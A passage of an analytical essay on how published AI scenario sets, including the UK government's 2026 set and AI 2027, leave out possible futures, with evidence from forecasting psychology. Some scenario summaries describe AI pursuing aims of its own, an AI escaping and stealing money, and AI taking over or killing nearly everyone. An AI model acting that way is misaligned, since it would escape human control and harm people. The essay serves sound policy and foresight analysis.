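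Writing the stories also removes futures, because a combination of positions can come about in many ways and a story describes only one. The 2026 team did quite well here, giving different causes to the two scenarios in which progress slows. In Slow Burn, computing power and data run short and current designs reach their limits, while in Open Frontier a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains. Neither scenario has progress slowing because the leading countries agreed to slow it, which would be a very different world for a regulator. Scores can also change as the stories develop. Slow Burn has a 3 for access in its own chapter and a 2 in the annex.

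### Revising instead of starting again

In 2026 GO-Science reviewed the old axes, decided they still captured the main uncertainties, and kept them with small changes. It completely rewrote the evidence and the stories, but four of the five new scenarios have a clear predecessor in the old set.

The office has good reasons to build on the 2023 scenarios, because departments across government were already using them and it wants everyone to plan from a shared baseline. But the reviewers had the old axes in front of them, and approving a list is much easier than noticing what is missing from it. The six axes now allow 64 combinations of extremes, and a team that reconsidered all 64 might have chosen different scenarios.

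The revision also lost a combination that the first set had. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, one of the 2023 scenarios, AI was extremely capable but people used it relatively little. The 2026 team merged it into Take-Off because both were about AI systems with dangerous goals of their own. Adoption is high in Take-Off, so the new set no longer includes a world with powerful but little-used AI. That combination was lost because the two scenarios overlapped on a different axis, and nobody seems to have rejected it as implausible.

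Users then narrow the set further. The Department of Health and Social Care took high AI capability as given, on the grounds that the question for the health service is how to deploy advanced AI, not whether it will exist. It used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and pushed each further into the future. So 32 combinations became 13, then five, then three. A health policy that passes those three has not been tested against a future in which AI progress slows down.

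The documents in this table would let an auditor see what each step removed.

| Step | Ask to see | Worry if |
|---|---|---|
| Question and date | The brief, with the futures it rules out | Nobody wrote down the exclusions |
| Participants | Names, employers and past work on other scenario sets | The people under test chose the tests |
| Axes | The long list of uncertainties and how the team grouped them | One end of an axis joins things that could come apart |
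| Two ends | Any middle positions the team considered | The middle would be the most likely outcome |
| How extreme | Where today's world sits on each axis | Today's world is at one end, or beyond it |
| Consistency check | Every rejected pair, with the reason and any dissent | The reasons are forecasts |
| Vote | The rule, and the votes for every candidate | The team counted votes for single scenarios only |
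| Stories | Other causes that could lead to the same outcome | Each outcome has one cause |
| Revision | The old combinations that have no successor | The team can't say why they went |

### What critics and defenders say about the workshop method

The UK exercise was more systematic than most. A typical workshop picks two axes, and its participants never see a list of 32. Abdelwahed and colleagues say that participants in such workshops consider only the factors they have time for, and write three to five stories. They also say that participants are prone to tunnel vision, which draws them to familiar futures, and to anchoring, which ties every story to the first assumption that someone mentions. The evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning corrects these biases, as it is meant to. Their third complaint is that an organisation can't afford to repeat the workshop every time conditions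 change.

Their alternative is a computer program that works out every future it can reach from a starting situation. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 (2¹⁵) possible combinations of wars between them, where a workshop would have four boxes. But with a limit of five events per story, the program produced eight of these combinations. The limit and the researchers' rules about which events could happen removed the rest. An auditor can read the program's assumptions, although it has no fewer of them than a workshop.

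Ramírez, Lang and Köhler, in the *MIT Sloan Management Review*, call the way large organisations usually develop scenarios expensive and too slow. Persson, Amann and colleagues, in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, describe the usual process as a black box in which stakeholders supply ideas, experts write the scenarios separately, and the stakeholders receive a finished set. There is also little agreed guidance on what makes a scenario good. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, found little research on the question, so they drew up criteria for crisis planning and tested whether different people would apply them in the same way.

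Defenders of small sets argue that large ones would confuse the people who have to use them. *The Scenario Culture* reports that three to five scenarios is a commonly recommended maximum for this reason. Defenders of workshops add that taking part matters in itself, since decision-makers are unlikely to act on a scenario they feel no ownership of. Ramírez and colleagues would build scenarios around their users and the assumptions those users have never examined. By that standard, a set that covers few combinations can still be useful if it challenges the right assumption. GO-Science doesn't claim that its scenarios are exhaustive. It advises departments to write their own versions and to test their plans against shocks, such as the large technology companies losing their lead.

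These are good arguments for publishing five stories, but they don't justify losing track of the other 27 combinations, which would fit on one page of an appendix with the reason each was left out.

### When a language model writes the draft

The newer practice of using AI to generate scenarios can also remove possible futures. In a survey described in the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), between 60% and 69% of foresight experts use AI for early research, such as scanning for trends and summarising them. Some also use it to write the scenarios. The OECD's *instant scenarios*, a prompt-by-prompt guide to doing so, warns users to check the results for bias, because scenarios should challenge assumptions and AI can reinforce them.

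The most direct test, *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026), compared scenarios written by people with scenarios written by three OpenAI models, the newest from 2023. GPT-4 had the least varied vocabulary. When asked in one session for scenarios set in 2030, 2040 and 2050, no model made the three dates meaningfully different. Experts still couldn't tell which scenarios the models had written. It is a bad combination for scenarios to pass as human work while barely changing over twenty years, though these results may not apply to current models, which write far better.

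Studies of newer models have mostly measured shorter pieces of writing. They usually use a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists, and then score each pair of answers for similarity. Identical answers score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three creativity tests, such as thinking up unusual uses for a fork. The models did as well as the people or better when scored one at a time, but their answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even when the researchers compared only models from different companies. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied.

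*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, reports that different models' answers to 100 open-ended questions had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Much of that similarity comes from answering the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, the mark that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity.

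Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case. But if scenarios were this uniform, about four in five drafts would contain the same idea.

Prompting may help. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably increased the variety of the answers. But *IDEAFix* (2026) found that although better prompts made single ideas more novel, the ideas of different models remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. That leaning is a particular problem for a team writing about AI, because the futures it most needs help with may depend on a war, an election or a shortage of electricity.

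The stage at which people use an AI model affects how varied their ideas are. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) compared metaphors that people wrote alone, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI polishing the explanation of a metaphor they had already thought of. Each metaphor was scored by how close it was to the centre of its group, so a higher score means less variety. Native English speakers scored 0.421 alone, 0.457 with the AI's ideas and 0.426 with polishing. Non-native speakers were more varied when writing alone, at 0.398, but the AI's ideas raised their score to 0.451, which removed most of the gap between the two groups. Independent raters generally gave higher marks to metaphors based on the AI's ideas, so each writer had a reason to use them even though they made the group's metaphors more alike.

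Dong and Yakura also had three models play the participants, using each person's real background. The best model produced 75.3% as much variety as the people who wrote alone. Replacing an expert panel with simulated experts could also reduce variety, although metaphors are very different from scenarios, so the percentage is unlikely to be the same.

Persson and colleagues tried the safer order, in which people choose before the model writes, at a Swedish city's waste company. Ten managers split into two groups, and each group picked one outcome for each of seven themes, which allowed 288 combinations. ChatGPT then turned each group's choices into a story while the managers listened to a presentation. The groups made the same choice on four themes, compared with about three expected by chance. Both chose more reuse, as much recycling as possible and digital tracking of most products, so they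 had settled on much of the same hopeful future before the model wrote anything. An auditor of a set that a model helped to write should ask for the prompts, the discarded drafts and whatever the participants wrote down before they saw the model's suggestions.

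## Why a narrow set of scenarios can look varied to its readers

Readers of a finished scenario set seldom see the discarded drafts or rejected combinations, so they judge its variety from a few stories with memorable titles. They are likely to overestimate that variety. Psychologists have studied the reasons for more than forty years, though mostly with questions about other subjects, such as floods, dice and the break-up of Canada.

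### Two stories that differ in one step

In "Harvest", the first of two invented stories about AI, an American company trains a new system in a data centre the size of a small town. The system takes over most of the company's research and starts designing its successor. A Chinese rival, four months behind, steals a copy. The White House takes control of the company and appoints a committee, which votes to stop work for six months while engineers look for hidden faults. They find one and fix it. By 2035 most cancers are curable and people work two days a week.

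"Nightfall" opens with an engineer who can't sleep. Her company has the same data centre, lead and Chinese rival, which steals the same system. The White House takes over and appoints its committee, but this committee votes to carry on. Nobody finds the fault, and by 2035 the system runs everything and most people are dead.

The two stories end very differently, and a reader will remember the endings and the sleepless engineer. But the stories share six features: training takes a giant data centre, one American company leads, AI takes over AI research, a Chinese rival is close behind, the theft succeeds, and the White House steps in. Up to the vote, both stories would test the ministry's licensing plan under the same conditions. *AI 2027* also branches into two endings.

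Suppose each of the six premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it. The chance that all six hold is then 26% (0.8^6). That is the combined chance of the two stories, whichever way the committee votes, which leaves a 74% chance of a future that appears in neither. A reader who thinks Harvest and Nightfall each have a 50% chance has treated all six premises as certain. Planners can encourage this mistake without meaning to. Abdelwahed and colleagues, for example, treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible, which readers can easily take to mean equally likely.

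People miss overlaps even in material much simpler than AI scenarios. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked people which sequence of colours they would rather bet on when rolling a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 59 people, 63% preferred red-green-red-red-red-green to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence begins with the shorter one, so it can never win unless the shorter one wins too. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the preference to the extra green, which made the mix look more like what such a die should produce. When they talked to people who had faced a similar choice, only a few seemed to have noticed that one sequence contained the other. Readers should find it harder still to spot six premises shared by two long stories.

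Some designers deliberately make the ending the main difference between scenarios. *The Scenario Culture* describes sets of one optimistic, one pessimistic and one neutral scenario, an approach that researchers have used for the future of smoking. This approach doesn't require the scenarios to differ in anything except how pleasant they are.

The scenarios in a set can also reach the same ending by quite different routes, like the climate model runs in which rich and poor worlds reached the same warming. *Foresight Forensics*, from the Institute for the Future, a research group in California, describes a set called *Crossroads* in which every scenario ends with the threat of nuclear war eliminated. The writer of *Crossroads* found that this ending felt very different each time, though a writer is bound to be more alert to such differences than a reader. The project also openly stated the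 premise its scenarios shared, that eliminating the threat is possible.

### More detail makes a story seem more likely

Two things can't both happen more often than either one does. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction rule, and they showed that people often break it when the two things make a good story.

In an April 1982 study, 245 students in British Columbia estimated the chances of events in the following year. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, although any such flood caused by a California earthquake would also count as a flood in North America.

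Professionals did no better. That July, the same researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave an average chance of 0.47%, more than three times as high, that both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen that year.

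The invasion matters because it supplies a cause. In another problem, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had one at all. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, which removed the causal link, the share fell to 29%.

Critics argue that much of the effect comes from the word "probability", which people use in several senses, and the error does become much rarer when researchers ask about numbers of people instead. But most people also made the error in the bet on the die, which didn't mention probability. Scenario readers get a story and no table of numbers, and people make the error under those conditions.

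Adding a cause to a scenario can make it seem to cover more possible futures, though it covers fewer. The theft in Nightfall becomes more convincing if the thief is an engineer with gambling debts, but most ways of stealing an AI model involve no such engineer. Readers of two vivid scenarios may therefore think the pair covers most of what could happen and see no reason to ask for a third.

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios stimulate the imagination and can establish that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios to judge how probable something is. They pointed out that a story makes an outcome with one chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. The licensing plan might have twenty independent ways to fail, each with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 33%, but a story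 about any one of them would seem far-fetched, so the set of scenarios may include none.

### Listing cases separately raises the total

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that how likely people think an event is depends on how it is described. A more detailed description brings to mind more reasons to expect it. When people separately estimate the chances that someone died of heart disease, cancer or any other natural cause, the three estimates add up to more than other people's single estimate for "natural causes". Psychologists call this the unpacking effect.

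People might take a question about cancer as a hint that it is likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The digit was obviously arbitrary, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

The effect isn't universal. In experiments by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reported in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, the parts sometimes added up to less than the whole. Usually, though, they add up to more.

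Each scenario in a published set has its own title, chapter and causes, while every future outside the set falls into a single vague category, "something else". Support theory predicts that people will overestimate how likely the futures with chapters are, and underestimate how likely "something else" is because nobody has divided it into cases.

### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who scored experts' forecasts for twenty years, tested whether imagining more futures would improve their judgement. Some experts worked through ways Canada might disintegrate, and others worked through possible futures for the Japanese economy. According to a summary of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* on the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards they thought every outcome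 was more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

Scaling the answers back down to 100% would not correct them, because the inflation was uneven. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, reports that it was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stay as they are, and that it increased with more detail. Suppose an expert starts with a 75% chance that Canada holds together and 25% that it breaks up. After the exercise the answers are 80% and 78%, which add up to 158%. Dividing both by 1.58 gives 51% and 49%. The expert's estimate of the chance of a break-up has nearly doubled without any new information about Canada.

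The exercises also made the experts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the 158% total, which is wrong whatever happened to Canada. Because Canada stayed together, any exercise that made people take its disintegration more seriously was going to look bad. If Quebec had left, the same exercise might have looked prescient.

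Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt their own. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but in these exercises they did worse. Specialists also inflated their probabilities more than well-informed outsiders, and foxes working on their own specialty inflated them most. When Tetlock's team pointed out the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original numbers, while foxes moved towards the ones they had reached during the exercise.

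Tetlock and Lebow found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* that hedgehogs, experts with strong theoretical commitments, were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. A hedgehog could read a varied set of scenarios and dismiss any that didn't fit their theory.

An organisation that wants to know whether its AI scenarios are varied enough will probably ask open-minded AI specialists. But these are also the readers most likely to find each story so convincing that they forget about the futures nobody wrote up. That they would forget those futures is an inference, because Tetlock asked his experts for probabilities, not whether a set of scenarios was varied.

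### Whether scenarios reduce overconfidence

Scenario planning is widely used but has had few experimental tests. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using it. Phadnis et al. (2015) reviewed the literature on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found only three experimental studies, all on students. Two tested its effect on confidence and reached conflicting conclusions.

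One of the two studies of confidence, *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), reports two experiments on people's confidence ranges and two on whether their beliefs were coherent. A confidence range is a pair of numbers that someone is, say, 90% sure the answer will fall between. People usually set these ranges too narrow, so a manager's 90% ranges for next year's oil price may contain the actual price only half the time. Schoemaker concluded that scenarios seem to help by using one bias against another. A detailed story makes an extreme price seem more likely than it is, which pushes an overconfident manager to widen the range. The conflicting result came from the other study, by Kuhn and Sniezek (1996).

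Schoemaker's explanation is compatible with Tetlock's result. If people start out too sure of one outcome, inflating the probabilities of the others brings them closer to the truth. Tetlock's experts started with probabilities that added up to about 100%, so the same inflation made their total too high. But even if Schoemaker is right, a narrow set can correct overconfidence only about what varies within it. Harvest and Nightfall might make a minister less sure how the race for advanced AI will end, but they would not weaken the minister's belief that training requires a giant data centre, and might strengthen it.

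There is better evidence that imagining alternatives to the past is useful. People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, and LeCompte reports that working through how things had looked at the time corrected part of this error in the experts' memories. Tetlock made the same point in a class published by Edge, a website for conversations between scientists, where he also warned that scenarios can lead people to give "too much probability to too many possibilities".

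*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a course on common errors of judgement in four years of forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored. The course took less than an hour and made people's forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate than a comparison group's. One version taught people to imagine more futures and to check that the probabilities of competing outcomes didn't add up to more than 100%. The improvement came from the training as a whole, so it is weak evidence about the effect of scenarios on their own.

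### What to do before reading the stories

The simplest precaution is to read the shared premises before the scenarios. Someone who has already read the set, ideally not one of its authors, lists its fixed assumptions on one page. The other readers estimate how likely each assumption is, given the ones above it, and multiply the estimates. For Harvest and Nightfall they might get the 26% from earlier, which would mean a roughly three-in-four chance that the future lies outside the set. The estimates will be rough, but a reader who has just written down 26% will find it hard to finish the stories thinking that one of the two must happen.

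Pointing out an overlap helps, at least sometimes. Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students two arguments about a bet on sequences of colours rolled with a die. One was that the longer sequence can't win without the shorter one, and the other was the intuitive argument for the longer one. The first is correct, and 76% of the students picked it. A similar explanation worked much less well in a problem about a woman's job and politics, where a personality sketch made the wrong answer feel right. Scenarios are more like the personality sketch than the dice, which is a reason to hand out the list before the stories.

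Readers can also unpack "something else" into specific futures. Before opening the set, each reader writes down several futures that differ from the shared premises, such as a Chinese company in the lead, a dozen companies level at the front, or strong models that run on ordinary computers. Unpacking will inflate the probabilities of these futures too, so the results aren't reliable, but at least the inflation will no longer favor only the published stories. If the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%, readers should go back to their first estimates instead of just scaling everything down.

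Probabilities are more useful for ranges of outcomes than for detailed stories. *The Scenario Culture* gives the example of electricity prices, which will almost certainly not follow the exact path in any scenario, so a probability for that path means very little. But someone can estimate the probability that between two and five companies will be at the frontier of AI in 2030, and later check whether that happened.

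In Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic argue that scenarios are often too broad to be useful and forecasts too narrow, and they propose using the two together. Planners write the scenarios, choose signposts (events that would show which scenario the world is heading for), and forecast those. Looking for signposts is also a quick way to expose a narrow set of scenarios. In Harvest and Nightfall, no event before the committee's vote would show which of the two stories was coming true.

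## What published AI scenarios vary and what they all assume

Harvest and Nightfall are a paragraph each, so a reader can find the six premises they share by comparing them. Published AI scenarios run to many thousands of words, and comparing them mostly reveals their differences, because the writers worked hardest on those. The text gives no sign of an event that happens in none of the scenarios. To find one, a reader needs a list of things that could have happened, made by someone who didn't write the scenarios.

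### How to find the fixed assumptions

The first step is to collect ten to fifteen uncertain factors from outside the scenario set. Other teams' long lists are a good source. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that consulted the makers of *AI 2027*, published definitions of all 25 factors it considered before choosing nine. It defines "public backlash", for instance, as over seven in ten people in the United States, Europe and China wanting work on better AI to stop altogether. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a Canadian government workshop, lists 21 variables that its scenarios mostly leave out, from pandemics to the competence of public officials. Scenarios from other fields can also suggest factors. Environmental writers, for example, have asked for decades what poorer countries will do. Finally, any way the plan itself could fail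 is also a factor.

Then turn each factor into a question, answer it for every scenario, and give the set one of four marks:

- **Varies**: the scenarios give different answers.
- **Fixed**: they all give the same answer.
- **Set aside**: the authors mention the factor but don't build any scenario around it.
- **Absent**: the scenarios give no answer.

A vague question nearly always makes a set of scenarios look more varied than it is. In the UK set of June 2026, the answer to "How much do countries cooperate on AI?" varies, with scores from 1 to 5. The answer to "Do the great powers stop competing over AI?" is always no, even at a score of 5. Both questions are fair, but a ministry whose plan depends on rivalry needs the second.

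A second person should mark the set separately. Where the two disagree, the question is probably too vague, or the scenario is.

### Six sets from 2025 and 2026

In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tell one story with two endings. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its research, China steals one of its models, and in late 2027 the company's staff find signs that their newest system has aims of its own. A small committee votes on whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using the system and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee members slow down, build a safer system and end up with enormous power.

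The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and in whether one developer or many dominate. In Plateau, progress stalls, and the world gets either cheap and useful AI or a wave of cyberattacks. In Big AI, a few American companies end up in charge. In Diplomacy, an AI system escapes and steals about $140,000, which frightens governments into cooperating for a while. Arms Race ends in either a war over Taiwan or a nervous truce, and Take-off ends in either abundance or machines taking over.

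GO-Science groups the five scenarios in the UK set by how capable AI is in 2030. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it matches most people at most of these tasks. In Take-Off, it beats experts at nearly all of them.

The Canadian exercise took place in Ottawa in March 2025, with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. Its background paper combined five speeds of progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, giving 30 combinations. The workshop used five scenarios: a stall, a fast-moving world with fragile systems, several controllable superintelligences, one controllable superintelligence, and superintelligence that nobody controls.

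*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, presents four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It defines each scenario by scoring AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects. Each scenario also has two variants in which some abilities run ahead or fall behind, for example with AI that stays forgetful or works only on computers.

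AI Pathways, from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, has only two scenarios. Both run to 2035, according to the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*. In one, people build powerful AI tools that don't act on their own. In the other, many groups develop technology separately and put defence first, an approach its supporters call d/acc. The institute chose them because most discussion concerns human-level AI, short timelines or centralised control, and people often mention these alternatives but seldom work them out in detail.

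These teams did not work independently. The advisers whom the Centre for Future Generations thanks include Kokotajlo and Lifland from *AI 2027*, both authors of the Canadian report, and Hobbs and Docherty from the OECD paper, so people behind three other sets commented on the European one. Shared wording also connects the British and OECD sets. In the OECD scenario of continued progress, people give AI systems high-level directions, and the systems then work "within these bounds towards a given objective". In two of the UK scenarios, published four months later, they work "within those bounds towards a given objective". Both sets also describe AI with a "basic understanding of people" in their slower worlds. Either the British team drew on the OECD paper or the two teams shared a source. Incidental details like these were also what to look for when checking whether environmental scenario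 writers had copied one another.

Scenario writers have sensible reasons to consult each other, and the advice may have improved every set. But because of that consultation, an assumption shared by all five sets is closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

### Thirteen questions, five sets

The table leaves out AI Pathways, which is more useful here as a source of questions. It supplied the one about tools.

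| Question | *AI 2027* | European set | UK set | Canadian set | OECD set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do the stories end? | fixed | varies | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| How fast does AI improve? | fixed | varies | varies | varies | varies |
| How many developers are at the front? | fixed | varies | varies | varies | set aside |
| Does AI pursue aims its makers didn't intend? | varies | varies | varies | varies | absent |
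| How quickly do organisations adopt AI? | fixed | varies | varies | set aside | set aside |
| Does the public resist? | fixed | varies | varies | set aside | set aside |
| Is there a war or recession with causes outside AI? | absent | varies | varies | set aside | set aside |
| Does rivalry between the great powers ease? | fixed | varies | fixed | set aside | set aside |
| Can someone train a leading model cheaply? | fixed | fixed | fixed | set aside | absent |
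| Does a developer outside the US take a clear lead? | fixed | fixed | fixed | absent | absent |
| Do builders choose tools over independent agents? | fixed | fixed | fixed | set aside | absent |
| Do rival companies agree limits among themselves? | fixed | fixed | absent | absent | absent |
| Do poorer countries change the outcome? | absent | fixed | absent | absent | absent |

The European set varies eight of the thirteen factors, the UK set six, the Canadian set three, and *AI 2027* and the OECD set one each. Another reader might mark a few cells differently. For example, the conflict that disrupts chip supplies in the UK's Open Frontier may have more to do with AI than the table implies. But no set varies any of the last five factors, and it would take a lot of disagreement to change that pattern.

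The sets cover the speed of progress well. Four of the five vary it, and together they range from AI that barely improves after 2025 to AI that far surpasses every human. If the ministry had tested a plan only against fast progress, it could improve on that plan by borrowing from any of those four.

The five factors that no set varies are more worrying. The ministry should start with cheap training, because it is the one that would break its plan. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list it among the omitted variables, describing it as sudden efficiency gains that would let people train AI on weaker or cheaper hardware. In one ending of Arms Race, governments worry that dangerous training might move to small underground sites, but this never happens.

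In five of the ten European endings, governments restrict openly published models that used more than 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations in training, much like the ministry's plan to license models above a certain size. Hobbs and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend held, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2027 could be matched in 2030 with about 4 × 10²⁴, because three years contain four and a half halvings. The 2030 model would be just as capable but would fall below even the lower limit by a factor of more than 20. The OECD paper presents this trend only as one of the reasons progress might continue, but the trend also makes the omitted future plausible.

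The same fictional American company, FrontierAI, starts out ahead in all five European scenarios. Chinese rivals sometimes catch up, but none takes a clear lead. The Centre for Future Generations seems to have accidentally removed the possibility of a clear Chinese lead.

The centre turned its nine factors into yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations (2⁹), and then discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four rules it describes leave 210 (512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4). For one rule, the centre assumed that a clear front-runner and a narrow American margin over China could not occur together without an international safety agreement. A "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and the American margin is "narrow" if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Both conditions can hold without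 an agreement if the front-runner is Chinese.

A Chinese lead may be unlikely, and the centre may have meant to leave it out. But a European government would want to consider one before deciding how much to depend on American AI, and the rule that excluded it looks like a point of logic.

AI Pathways is the only set in which people could have agents and choose tools instead. In the other sets, when AI systems remain tools, it is mostly because agents don't work well enough. In one OECD variant, developers can't get AI to stay on track over long tasks, and in the European Plateau, agents keep failing at complicated work. Slow Burn is a partial exception, because laws and public opinion limit how much people let AI do on its own, but companies still build agents.

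It is unclear whether they would. According to a reader who commented on the Foresight Institute's announcement, the report found that nearly every expert interviewed preferred the tool future, at least in the near term. The same reader had polled members of the forum where the announcement was posted about banning AI agents, and only one of 39 voted in favour. Someone from the project replied that the interviewees had mostly seen tools as an interim step, which would leave the option of building more independent AI later. A tools scenario can be plausible even if few people want it, but its writers have to explain why no company builds agents anyway.

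Agreements between companies hardly appear in these scenarios. In Diplomacy, companies share their safety techniques and one calls for a ban on models above a certain capability, but governments set the actual limits. If the leading companies had already agreed on a shared limit, a licensing law could reinforce or undercut it, and none of these scenarios would help an official find out which.

Poorer countries mostly have little influence on events. In one European ending they get a share of a 25% tax on licensed AI companies, and in Take-off their software firms fall behind because they can't afford the best agents. In Arms Race, India helps lead an attempt at mediation, but the United States refuses to pause.

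### When an assumption looks like a finding

Scenario writers decide what happens, so an event can appear in every scenario without being certain. The writers may have thought it inevitable, never considered the alternative, or defined their axes in a way that ruled the alternative out. Officials call a plan robust if it works in every scenario, and they are tempted to treat anything that happens in every scenario as certain.

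The last of GO-Science's seven key findings for its 2026 scenarios is that global competition is expected to continue. But strategic competition continues even at the top of the cooperation axis, so no scenario could have contradicted this finding. The same is true of the findings that AI capabilities and adoption will increase, because even the bottom of the capability axis has substantially better systems and the bottom of the adoption axis has widespread use.

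GO-Science finds that a few companies will go on dominating the frontier of AI, but in one of its scenarios, Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete there. Readers can see that the scenarios left the question open, so GO-Science evidently reached its conclusion by weighing evidence.

GO-Science says its findings come from research and expert consultation as well as from the scenarios, and great-power competition probably will continue. But it would be a mistake to count the five scenarios as five more reasons to think so. Just as the ministry's licensing plan passed its own scenarios, a British export policy could pass all five of these and still fail if the United States and China settled their differences over AI.

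The five sets in the table contain 26 stories, counting each ending separately and leaving out the OECD variants. Nobody trains a leading model cheaply in any of them, so a licensing plan could pass all 26 tests without facing cheap training, the case that matters most. Adding more sets won't help if they also leave out that case.

The European set raises a similar problem. The Centre for Future Generations decided against assigning likelihoods to its scenarios, yet one of its five key takeaways is that non-disruptive scenarios are unlikely, since "there is no business-as-usual scenario". It argues that widespread use of existing AI would be enough to change work and culture. That argument has to be judged on its own, because the lack of an uneventful scenario in the set shows only that the centre didn't write one. The nearest is A bright winter, one of the endings of Plateau, in which AI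 stocks crash, progress slows, and most people have time to adapt.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota partly avoid this problem. Their main conclusion is that governments must prepare for superintelligence, and three of their five scenarios contain it, which would look circular if the scenarios were their only evidence. But they say they favoured extreme scenarios because planners neglect them. They also argue separately that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would justify preparing, because the stakes are so high. A reader can reject that argument, but it doesn't depend on how many of the scenarios include superintelligence.

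Readers can quickly test any list of findings by asking, for each one, which scenario could have shown it to be wrong. If none could, the finding is a premise, and readers should ask what evidence supports it.

### Moving technology, still society

Another criticism of AI scenarios is that they vary how quickly AI improves but assume that voters, companies and ministries respond in much the same way each time. If that is right, the scenarios will be least useful to governments, whose job is largely to deal with those groups.

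The OECD set fits the description best. Hobbs and colleagues write that regulation, the economy, public opinion and the ownership of AI could all affect the pace of progress, and that the size and direction of the effects are uncertain. But they treat these as influences on AI's abilities, and only the abilities differ between the scenarios. They suggest that progress could stall because training ever larger models stops bringing gains, investors pull out, the public turns against AI, or governments halt development on purpose or by accident.

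If AI stalls because of a technical limit, a minister can keep encouraging hospitals to use what exists, but doing so may lose the minister the next election if AI stalls because the public has revolted. The OECD scores would be the same in both cases, just as a rich world and a poor one could have the same emissions in the climate models.

The European set has a subtler version of the problem. The Centre for Future Generations left out factors that it considered too far "upstream" or "downstream" of the others. It treated public backlash as upstream, because backlash would matter mainly by making companies stop building larger models or by making a treaty more likely. It treated job losses as downstream, because they would depend largely on how independently AI could work. These exclusions usefully keep the nine remaining factors from overlapping, but they also mean that the 512 combinations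 don't vary backlash separately, although people might respond to AI by refusing to use it, voting for a populist or going on strike.

The writers put some of this back in the stories. In Diplomacy, millions of people avoid AI and support businesses that promise to use only human staff, and public pressure helps push governments to cooperate. In the other scenarios, the public mostly just talks about AI. Families and friends discuss it at the dinner table in three of the five scenarios, and the protests in Arms Race have little effect.

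The turning point in *AI 2027* is a decision made by a handful of people on a committee. The public is hostile in both endings but doesn't determine either.

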